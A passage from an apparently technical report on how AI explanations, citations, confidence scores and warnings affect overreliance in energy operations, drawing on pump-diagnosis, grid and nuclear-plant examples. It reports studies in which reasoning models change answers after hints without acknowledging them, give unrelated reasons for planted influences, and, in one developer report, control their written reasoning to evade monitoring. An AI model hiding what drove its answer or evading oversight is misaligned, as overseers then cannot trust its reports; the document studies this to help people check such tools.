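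The project already has a suitable case in the fourth scenario, where the true condition is known and the majority vote is wrong. Researchers could show it to maintenance analysts among several correct diagnoses, give the LIME chart to only half of the analysts, and count how many in each group accept the wrong diagnosis.

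## How written explanations from language models mislead

VIPER also has a help page where users can type a question and get a written answer from a language model. Such an answer can cover things an attribution chart can't, such as what a fault leads to or what staff did last time, but it can also go wrong in more ways. In many energy tools, an optimiser or a diagnostic model produces the recommendation and a language model only writes the text around it. The language model has only the information the other program passes to it, and it may fill the gaps with plausible details.

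### Four faults

Suppose a power line is at 108% of its limit and an assistant recommends opening a connection at a nearby substation. Its written explanation could mislead the operator in four ways.

A language model's written explanation could contain a false statement, for example that an action reduces a power line's loading to 85% when the simulation shows 97%. The operator can find this error by comparing the explanation with the simulation.

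A language model's explanation could be true but incomplete. Suppose it correctly says that a recommended action will bring the loading on a power line down to 91%, but doesn't mention that a neighbouring line would go to 104% if a certain transformer failed. Every sentence would pass a fact check, so the operator would have to check the neighbouring line to find the problem, and the explanation gives no reason to do that.

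The assistant could also have composed its explanation after reaching its answer. For example, it may have proposed an action because a similar one appears in last month's log, but cited lower losses and steadier voltage as the reasons. Those benefits may be real, so checking them won't reveal the log's influence. The operator would want to know about that influence if the log entry came from a day when another line was out of service.

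Finally, the assistant could base its answer on the wrong document. In July, it might take the line's limit from the winter edition of a procedure. Overhead lines can carry more current in cold weather, so the limit would be too high, even though the quotation and arithmetic are correct. Operators who check the text against the source will find that they match, and will notice the problem only if they check the document's date.

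Faithfulness tests check for rationales written after the answer. An explanation can pass them and still contain a false number, leave out an overload or use the wrong procedure.

### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Researchers can't easily read a language model's reasons from its internal calculations, so they usually change the input instead. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint added, and see whether the answer moves to the one the hint suggests. If it does, the hint made the difference and a faithful explanation should mention it. The result is a disclosure rate:

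disclosure rate = changed answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint / all answers that changed to match the hint

A maintenance engineer could run the same test on a pump diagnosis. The model might diagnose a clogged intake from the sensor readings alone, then a worn bearing when the prompt adds that the shift supervisor suspects a bearing. Its second explanation might cite the vibration and the motor temperature, but both readings were also in the first prompt, so they can't explain the change.

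In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model's written reasoning mentions the cues that influence its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, which shifted the models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Many newer models have since been released.

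Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The questions were not chosen to represent energy work. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

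The models acknowledged the illicit answer key 79.4% of the time, but the professor's opinion only 53.9% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. This is a problem for control rooms, where an illicit answer key is unlikely but operators routinely work with a senior colleague's opinion and yesterday's recommendation.

These rates also depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement. The 53.9% for the professor hint comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for key phrases, gave 97.3%. Suppose a diagnosis begins by noting the supervisor's suspicion, then goes through the readings as if the conclusion rested on them alone. The phrase search would count this as disclosure, but the stricter judge might not.

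DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate also varied with the test, from 39% in Anthropic's to 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore describes one model under one test, and an energy company can't apply it to its own tool.

A high disclosure rate can also obscure how often a model follows hints. Seed-1.6-Flash followed 22.4% of the hints and acknowledged 39.7% of those it followed, while Qwen3.5-27B followed 44.6% and acknowledged 68.3%. Multiplying each model's rate of following hints by the share it left unacknowledged gives about 14% for both, so a user would encounter a hidden influence about equally often with either model.

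Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict how the model will answer a similar question. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model sees a question and the first model's answer and reasoning, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question. A building manager could do something similar. If an assistant recommends charging the battery because electricity will be expensive in the evening, the manager can enter a low evening price and ask again. If the recommendation doesn't change, the price was not the deciding reason.

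### Reasoning, summaries and later explanations

Young's main results concern the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, but many tools show users only the answer. Young also searched both the reasoning and the final answers for key phrases. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. The phrase search is crude, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. An operator who sees only the final answer may miss an influence that is stated in the reasoning.

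The provider may summarise a model's reasoning before showing it to the user. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may drop doubts and changes of mind, and that an explanation written for users may favour clarity or persuasion. They did not measure these losses. But a page of reasoning that goes back and forth between a worn bearing and a clogged intake, for example, could reach the engineer as "bearing wear, based on rising vibration".

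Asking the tool for its reasons afterwards is not a reliable remedy. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this with three open models in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They used requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", and the models almost always included Einstein in their answers. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave him out and gave a reason. Some reasons were absurd, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups.

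Across 50 such requests, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of answers before the reason was planted and in 7% to 44% afterward, depending on the model and the type of reason. The researchers then asked why the name was missing, and the table shows how often the reply gave the planted reason.

| | Plausible reason | Absurd reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
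| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Instead of the planted reason, the models often gave unrelated ones, such as a wish to cover a variety of fields. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if it presented the planted reason as part of the model's own decision, so a looser standard would give higher disclosure rates. Planted sentences are also an artificial way to influence a model. Still, the test is directly relevant to chat tools in control rooms, because an operator who asks "Why didn't you suggest redispatch?" gets a newly written text that may not match what led to the recommendation.

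### What developers report about their newest models

Energy companies often build their tools on models from the large AI developers, so they depend partly on what those developers publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and argues that no single test of a model's written reasoning is enough. Hint tests reveal reasons that a model composed after reaching its answer. Researchers can also alter or delete part of the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it, or reword it to see whether the exact wording carries hidden information.

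None of the three developers reports a full set of such tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results but use different measures, and Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less in more powerful models. In some of OpenAI's scenarios, however, GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model released in September 2026, was less faithful than an earlier model.

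Astra is also better than its predecessors at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. OpenAI cautions that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A utility can't infer from these findings how often an explanation of a pump diagnosis will be unfaithful, but it has reason not to assume that switching to a newer model will make the explanations more faithful.

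### Wrong context at a nuclear plant

The report on VIPER's four test cases also describes trials of language models on nuclear plant material. Walker and colleagues used small open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 for text and CogVLM2 for images. In one trial, they asked a model what a CWS in a nuclear plant is and what its main components are. At Salem, CWS means circulating water system, the river-water cooling system whose pumps VIPER diagnoses.

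Without any documents, the model described a "condensate water system" with ten components. When the researchers supplied text about a criticality warning system, also abbreviated CWS, the model described radiation alarms and evacuation planning. When they supplied pages from the right technical report, it correctly described the circulating water system and listed six groups of components.

A single question can't show how often a model goes wrong, but this one shows that the form of an answer reveals little about whether it is right. All three answers were orderly lists in a confident tone, and the one based on the warning system reasonably summarized the text the researchers had supplied. An engineer at Salem would spot the mistake at once, but a newcomer might not. A mix-up between two revisions of the same procedure would be much harder to notice than one between a pump and an alarm.

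In another trial, the software first had to find the right document among Salem's work orders. When asked what happens if an inverter drive fails in a TWS unit, it answered that several components would lose their 5-volt supply, that there would be no backup power, and that staff should replace the inverter drive in the control system. Walker and colleagues present this answer as a success because the work order supports its key phrases.

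But the work order seems to be about a different device. TWS probably stands for travelling water screen, a moving filter that keeps debris out of the cooling water, and its inverter drive would control the speed of the motor. The answer describes an inverter that powers electronics in a control cabinet. If TWS does mean travelling water screen, the answer is fairly accurate but explains the wrong fault, and an engineer who followed it would inspect power supplies while debris built up on a stopped screen.

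In the other published example, a user asked whether to report a fish that had got into the trash racks, the bars that keep large debris out of the water intake. The software found two work orders from 2010 and repeated their statement that the Atlantic sturgeon was not endangered and therefore not reportable, although the user had not said that the fish was a sturgeon. The software also found a 2011 work order whose title refers to a four-hour report to the nuclear regulator over a dead endangered animal, but left it out of the answer.

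The sturgeon rule was out of date as well. In 2012, US authorities listed the Atlantic sturgeon as endangered along much of the East Coast, including the Delaware River, where Salem draws its water. The answer ended with a warning that its information stopped in 2011 and the rules might have changed. A user who read that far would have had a reason to ask someone, but the opening sentence still gave the wrong impression.

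### Misread diagrams and charts

Walker and colleagues also tested whether models could describe images, because much of a plant's documentation consists of diagrams. Four models each described four diagrams of the cooling systems at Salem and the neighbouring Hope Creek plant. Fourteen of the 16 descriptions passed, but a description could pass while missing up to half of the components and connections.

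When describing VIPER's diagnosis screen, CogVLM2 got most of the readings right, but it skipped one of the seven numbered areas and added a nonexistent panel with a search bar. It also misread DT, which stands for differential temperature, as "decision tree" on this screen and as "digital thermometer" in a LIME chart.

One misreading by CogVLM2 could have made a user more likely to diagnose fouling, which an unusually high temperature rise suggests. A chart on the screen shows how common each temperature rise was in the past, and a line marks the current value, which was 16.6 °F. CogVLM2 put the peak of the historical values at about 12 °F, when it was about 14, and didn't mention the line. A user who relied on the description would think the current rise was about 4.6 degrees above the most common value, when it was about 2.6 degrees above.

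The description of the LIME chart also contradicts itself. It identifies the inboard bearing temperature as the most important sign of an unhealthy pump, then in the next sentence says the most important sign is the motor winding temperature. However, the model correctly identified motor current as the strongest evidence for a healthy pump, even though the researchers had deliberately cut off part of the chart's title.

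Walker and colleagues conclude that CogVLM2 can accurately describe every area of the screen, but their detailed results are less favorable. They also say that such models need more fine-tuning for technical images. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so these trials are more useful for identifying the kinds of error to look for than for estimating how often a current model makes them.

### Checking the text with software

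Few engineers have time to check every sentence, so developers try to automate the task. Walker and colleagues used a method that splits an answer into separate claims and looks for support for each one in a trusted document. The score is

factual score = supported claims / all claims in the answer

The better of two automatic checkers identified 96% of the claims that people considered supported. But people agreed with only 77% of its "supported" labels. VIPER's help page uses this checker to shade sentences green, so at that rate almost a quarter of the claims it marked as supported would be unsupported.

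The checker did no better when models had to describe differences between the Salem and Hope Creek cooling systems. It accepted nine of 15 answers, and people accepted only five of those nine.

A better checker would still miss omissions, because the formula counts only the claims in the answer. An explanation of a switching action could contain five true claims about the line the action relieves and score 100% without mentioning the line it overloads. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure how much of the relevant information an answer covers.

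Another option is to have language models judge the whole explanation. Li and colleagues tried this in software security with a jury of three OpenAI models. They gave the jury a piece of code, another model's analysis of its weaknesses, and a reference answer. Even so, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. For one of the three models whose analyses it judged, its labels matched the human ones in 42% of cases, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%.

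In one case, the jury unanimously accepted an analysis that described a serious memory error in convincing technical detail. Two human reviewers rejected it because the mechanism it described can't occur. The two reviewers agreed moderately well across the cases, so the task was difficult but feasible. A grid company that uses one language model to review another's switching explanations could have the same problem.

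A grid simulation is a more independent check and would let researchers score the plan and the explanation separately. For example, an assistant might propose 100 plans, 10 of which would cause an overload, and mention the overload in only 3 of those 10 explanations. It would score 90% on a test of the plans alone, but an operator who relied on the explanations to catch unsafe plans would miss 7 of the 10.

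### Fluency and length

A language model writes just as fluently about the wrong system as about the right one, so its good prose is a poor sign of competence. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a literature review on AI in nuclear plants, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) warn that staff who don't recognise a chatbot's errors may draw wrong conclusions from them. Staff who do recognise the errors may trust the tool less in future.

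An explanation's length can also mislead readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions outside the energy field, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers adjusted the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

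Length is also an unreliable sign of faithfulness. Anthropic's 2025 study found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, while Young found no consistent relationship across the 12 models. The model with the longest typical reasoning ranked tenth for disclosure, and the model with the second-shortest ranked second. In the Salem trial, the answer written without any documents listed more components than the correct answer.

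A long explanation also takes more effort to check because it contains more claims. Yamani and colleagues note that a large amount of retrieved information can bury important messages. If an explanation doesn't mention the overload on the neighbouring line until the ninth sentence, an operator with several alarms sounding may never read that far.

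## Whether source links reduce overreliance

A link to a source lets an engineer check a language model's explanation against a text the model didn't write. The link can reduce overreliance if the engineer reads the source and it reveals an error, or if the link itself makes the engineer more careful. But it can also make the model seem competent and a wrong answer look well researched. There is some evidence for both effects, all of it from outside the energy sector.

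### How a tool produces a cited answer

Suppose a power line has a continuous rating of 500 megawatts, which it can carry indefinitely, and an emergency rating of 600 megawatts, which it can carry for 15 minutes before it gets too hot and sags too far. An operator asks an assistant for the continuous rating. The assistant answers 600 megawatts and links to the correct manual, which lists both ratings and is 200 pages long.

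With retrieval-augmented generation, the error could have arisen before the operator asked anything. Software first splits the manual into passages, often a few hundred words long, so that it can fetch only the relevant ones. If it separates a table's column headings from its rows, one passage will contain the numbers 500 and 600 without the headings that identify them.

The software then turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question. A common way to compare them is

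similarity = (q · s) / (‖q‖ ‖s‖)

where q is the list for the question and s the list for the passage. The result is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing. The tool fetches the passages with the highest scores, perhaps the top five. However, a passage about the line's emergency rating is about nearly the same thing as one about its continuous rating, and last year's manual is about the same thing as this year's. The right passage could come sixth.

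Assistants that search the web also decide whether to search and what to search for. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In conversations that users donated, nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the assistants' search queries had fewer than 15. A query that left out the word "continuous" could return either rating.

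Next, the language model receives the question and the fetched passages and writes the answer. It may misread a passage or fill a gap with something it learned in training. Some models add the links as they write, while other systems search for a matching document afterwards. That search will usually find a document on the right topic, even if the answer came from somewhere else.

### Support and use

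A passage supports an answer if the answer follows from it. Researchers usually apply this standard to citations, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026). The model used a passage if the answer would have been different without it. A passage can therefore support an answer that the model took from elsewhere. Amani and colleagues also found that some claims in the assistants' answers depended on pages the search had returned but the answer didn't cite.

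To confirm today's rating, an operator only needs a passage that supports the answer. Whether the assistant relied on that passage matters for later answers. Suppose the assistant took the rating from an old log entry and then linked to the manual, which happened to agree. If the company lowers the rating next month, the assistant may repeat the old number and link to the new manual.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) and its utility (whether it helps them with their task). A link added after the answer is generated can be useful without being faithful, and users may not see the difference. In interviews reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, et al., 2025), one participant with extensive knowledge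 of language models described a citation as a kind of explanation because it implies that the information came from that source.

### How often citations support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim it was cited for in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

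Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, at 77%, but Opus 4.6 scored 54%. GPT-5.2 scored 59%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. Raising the maximum number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of claims that the cited page supported from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages.

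These figures may make citations look worse than they are. If a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers' software applied it to every preceding sentence without a link, including some the model may not have meant to cite. A language model then judged whether the linked page supported each claim, and counted the claim as unsupported if the page left the matter uncertain. A claim counted as unsupported can still be true. The researchers, from PricewaterhouseCoopers, reviewed only 50 to 100 of these judgements by hand.

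Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions, models and standards, so none of them gives a general error rate for citations. An assistant that searches only a company's own manuals could do better or worse.

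The assistant's answer about the line rating fits the pattern Onweller and colleagues found. Its link works and leads to a manual on the right topic, but the manual contradicts the claim. A crude check might miss the contradiction because the number 600 appears in the manual beside the name of the line.

### The main experiment

Kim and colleagues tested how sources affect reliance in a study of 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a prepared response from a fictional AI system, and half of these responses were wrong. The response came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

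| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points without an explanation and by about 6 points with one. With 308 answers in each cell, the margin of error for these differences is roughly 6 or 7 points, so only the larger drop is clear. Sources also seemed to make people accept more right answers, but chance could explain that increase.

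Many AI tools show both an explanation and sources. In this experiment, people who saw both accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw the answer alone, so the sources did little more than offset the harm done by the explanation.

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly without help. Many participants would have given the wrong answer without the AI, so the high rates in the bottom row don't mean that the AI misled three quarters of the participants.

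Removing the explanation and keeping the sources would lead people to reject more right answers. Suppose people behaved the same way with a tool that is right 95% of the time. Over 1,000 answers, those who saw only sources would accept about 4 fewer wrong answers than those who saw both, but would reject about 62 more right ones. Sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of line ratings but probably isn't of routine questions about maintenance records.

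Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because there were only three contradictory explanations and the researchers hadn't planned them, the questions themselves may account for part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could look for contradictions and highlight them. In the line-rating case, it might flag an explanation that listed 600 megawatts as the continuous rating and then included a 15-minute limit.

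The experiment's conditions also favoured source links. The links came from a different AI product than the answers, and the researchers found them to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the source often showed when an answer was wrong. A source can't show this when the tool has used the wrong document, as with the winter edition of the line limits.

### How often people open links

Participants opened at least one link for 25.8% of the answers that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them.

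When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people without links. Reading the sources may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely to open links. People also took longer when they opened links, at 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.1.

In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT on a video call with a researcher watching. They checked sources in about 64% of cases, far more often than the online participants. The setting may have made them more diligent, and a supervised demonstration of a control-room tool could similarly overstate how often operators would use its links.

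### Irrelevant links

Source links can affect people's trust in an answer even if nobody opens them. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one link and 8.17 with five. The chatbot wrote its answers before other software searched the web for matching pages, so the links didn't show what the model had used.

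Some participants saw links that belonged to other people's questions. Ding and colleagues conclude that even these irrelevant links increased trust, but the evidence is weak. In their statistical model, links raise trust by 0.39 points and irrelevance lowers it by 0.27, so answers with irrelevant links score only 0.13 points above answers without links. They report one direct comparison between the two, limited to irrelevant links that people checked, and found no reliable difference.

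People checked the links for 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. A check meant moving the mouse over a link, which showed only the web address. Answers with checked links received lower trust ratings, but people may check the answers they already doubt, so this doesn't establish that checking reduced trust. Their trust in later answers did not fall reliably after a check.

Ding and colleagues measured trust but not reliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people more confident in their own answers even when the AI was wrong, but people still accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

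### Evidence in the same window

Far more people look at evidence when they don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online participants to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could open two evidence documents in the same window with one click each. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

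One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of how certain the AI was, and a third saw no real explanation. Participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. There was no reliable difference between the groups in how often they used wrong verdicts.

Overreliance was low, at about half the rate in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the evidence may not be the reason. Every participant had access to it, so there is no group without it for comparison. The rate may instead be low because participants could ask for more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer, and because the AI displayed how certain it was, which affected how often people used its verdicts.

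The experiment gives better evidence that people can use explanations as a substitute for reading the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Kim and colleagues saw a similar but weaker tendency with links. An operator who gets a fluent paragraph about a line's rating may feel less need to look at the table.

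Factors besides the placement of the evidence probably also led so many people to read it. The explanations referred to the documents, and people may take fact-checking more seriously than trivia. The documents also didn't name their sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. A table of line ratings is almost all numbers, so it could reassure an operator who doesn't read the column headings.

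### Checking the line rating

In the line-rating case, the operator believes that the line can carry 600 megawatts indefinitely. At 570 megawatts, the line seems to be at 95% of its limit but is at 114% of its continuous rating. The operator could leave it there for hours, although the manual allows such a load for only 15 minutes.

The table compares ways to show the source. The times are assumptions for illustration, and the last column is based on an assumed 30 value lookups per operator shift.

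| What the tool shows | What the operator has to do | Time per check | Time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the manual | Search 200 pages for the right table, then read the row, headings and notes | 4 minutes | 2 hours |
| Link to the page | Find the row and match it to the headings and notes | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Quoted row with headings, conditions and revision date | Read the row | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |

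An operator who follows a link to the manual can find the error, but few operators could spare two hours a shift for such checks. Skipping most of them could even seem reasonable if a check is worth doing only when its benefit exceeds the effort. A link to the specific page makes it practical to check important values. Quoting the relevant row lets the operator compare the answer with the source almost as quickly as reading the answer.

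The quotation might read: "Line 14. Continuous: 500 MW. Emergency, 15 minutes: 600 MW. Summer, air temperature up to 35 °C. Revised 3 March 2026." The operator can check the headings to see whether the assistant has confused the two ratings, and the line's name to see whether it picked the wrong row. From the conditions, the operator can tell whether the rating applies at 38 °C. The revision date helps only if the operator knows which revision is current, so the software should also mark outdated documents.

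The software should copy the row directly from the manual. If the language model retypes it, the same misreading that produced the wrong answer could also put 600 under "continuous" in the quotation. The software also has to keep the row and its headings together when it splits the document. Otherwise the operator will see two unlabelled numbers, one of which matches the answer.

Even an exact quotation from the manual can omit relevant information. For example, a notice elsewhere might temporarily lower a line's rating because of a damaged joint, and the quoted row would not show the change. The tool should therefore show the row with a link to its page and search for notices about the same line.

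### Tests with energy staff

No published experiment appears to have tested whether source links change how often energy staff accept wrong answers. In their 2025 review of AI in nuclear plants, Yamani and colleagues only propose experiments on how retrieval affects the way operators check a language model's answers. The tests they were running at the time won't show whether links help, because they examine whether colours that mark the model's confidence affect behaviour, trust and eye movements. The team was also adding a comparison between university students and employees of Idaho National Laboratory.

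A proper test would compare the three ways of showing the line rating by counting how many planted errors people accept with each. Researchers would need about 300 planted errors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 10-point drop that Kim and colleagues found. If each person saw five, the test would need about 60 people per version, and more if each person's responses tend to be alike.

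Companies that already use tools with citations could start by logging how often staff open the links. This requires no planted errors and doesn't interfere with live operations. The logs would not show whether staff noticed mistakes, but if staff very rarely open the links, that would be a good reason to put the quoted source next to the answer.

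## Stated limitations, confidence scores and warnings

An operator can check a line rating against the manual, but no document contains tomorrow's electricity demand or the right response to an outage that has never happened. For outputs like these, developers can only tell users how likely the tool is to be wrong. They do this in at least five ways, shown here for the pump diagnosis.

| Message | Example | What the engineer learns about today's diagnosis |
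|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important results." | Nothing, because the text never changes |
| Record of known errors | "Missed 6 of the last 20 diffuser faults" | Which error to look for |
| Confidence score | "Bearing wear, 85%" | How likely the diagnosis is to be right, if the score is reliable |
| Out-of-range warning | "Water temperature above any in the training data" | That the confidence score may not apply |
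| Refusal to recommend | "No diagnosis. Inspect the pump." | That the engineer has to decide without the tool |

The only way to ensure that users don't accept a wrong output is to withhold it, but withholding uncertain outputs also removes some that are right. Suppose a tool diagnoses 1,000 pumps but withholds the 100 lowest-confidence diagnoses, 60 of which would have been right. Engineers then have to diagnose those 100 pumps on their own to avoid at most 40 wrong diagnoses.

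### What a confidence score means

If a score is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 outputs marked 90% are right. With only 100 outputs, chance alone would usually give anything from 84 to 96, so a manager who counts 86 has no reason to blame the score. To test a tool over its whole range, engineers group the outputs by confidence and compare each group's score with its results:

calibration error = Σ (outputs in group / all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

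If 570 of 600 outputs marked 95% confident are right, that group has no calibration error. If 280 of 400 outputs marked 80% confident are right, that group is 10 points too confident. Weighting each group by its share of the outputs gives an overall calibration error of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, or 4 points.

A confidence score can be calibrated and still be useless for deciding which diagnoses to check. Suppose Tool A gives all of its 1,000 diagnoses a score of 90%, and 900 are right. Tool B gives 800 diagnoses a score of 99%, and 792 of them are right. It gives another 200 a score of 54%, and 108 of them are right. Both tools are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. But an engineer with time for 200 thorough checks can find 92 of Tool B's 100 errors by checking the diagnoses scored 54%. With Tool A, the engineer has to choose diagnoses at random and will find about 20 of the 100 errors.

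A good score also gives the engineer the value of p in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a 4-minute check was worthwhile if more than 1 diagnosis in 30 was wrong, so the engineer should check any diagnosis with a confidence below about 97%.

### Ordinary days and storms

A confidence score can be well calibrated over a whole year but unreliable on the days that matter most. Suppose a grid tool gives 1,000 recommendations a confidence score of 90% over a year. If about 900 are correct, the score passes a calibration test for the year, even if many of the errors fall on those days.

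| | Recommendations marked 90% | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Storms | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| Whole year | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

During a storm, nearly half of the recommendations that the tool shows with 90% confidence are wrong, although an operator who sees that score expects only one in ten to be. The tool learned to recognize a safe grid mostly from days with few lines out of service, but in a storm several lines may be out at once and power may flow in patterns that the training data hardly covers.

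The random forest that predicted motor temperatures at Salem had the same problem. On inputs outside the range of its training data, its 95% intervals missed the true temperature more than half the time.

Grid agents can also do well under one kind of disturbance and badly under another. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes tests of an agent on a small simulated grid. The agent kept the grid running for about 95% of the normal time under random disturbances, but scored below 30% on all three measures under a different type of disturbance. These tests measured performance rather than calibration, but a confidence score based on the first result would have been far too high for the second.

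A company can look for this problem by measuring calibration separately for storms, heatwaves and days with several lines out, though it will have little data for each. With 50 storm recommendations, the 52% in the table has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is still small enough to show that 90% is wrong.

An out-of-range warning, which tells users that a reading lies outside the model's training data, is meant to cover the remaining cases. Walker and colleagues say users should question the model's confidence for such readings. But the warning is useful only if it is selective, and VIPER's appeared in all four test cases.

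### Warnings before the task

General warnings are easy to add, and an experiment on personnel selection, rather than energy decisions, suggests that they change behaviour a little. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that rated them. Each participant did this for two different jobs, and each time the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one.

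One group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

In the first task, people who had read about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of details about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. In the second task, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' chatbot conversations, compared with 15 seconds in the basic-instructions group. However, only 4 of the 18 measures of checking differed reliably between these groups. The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible but had no reliable effect on their checking.

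Neither message improved the choices. People warned about errors picked about 4.4 of the five best applicants in both tasks, while the group with basic instructions picked 4.1 and then 4.5, so there was little room for improvement. In the second task, the extra checking also went into the transcripts, which did not reveal the dashboard's errors. A warning that doesn't show where to look can easily lead people to check the wrong place.

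The warned group nevertheless rated its own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. If an energy company opens every session with a disclaimer, its staff could therefore feel more careful without catching more errors.

The result for responsibility conflicts with flight-simulator research by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people who were responsible for their performance checked more and made better decisions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility may help only when people have to answer for how they decide rather than for the outcome. That explanation doesn't fully account for their own result, since their participants expected questions about their reasoning. They also suggest that people in any experiment may expect someone to judge them, so a reminder adds little.

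The first life-support experiment is also evidence against relying on general warnings, because 43% of the aided students followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had heard such a warning.

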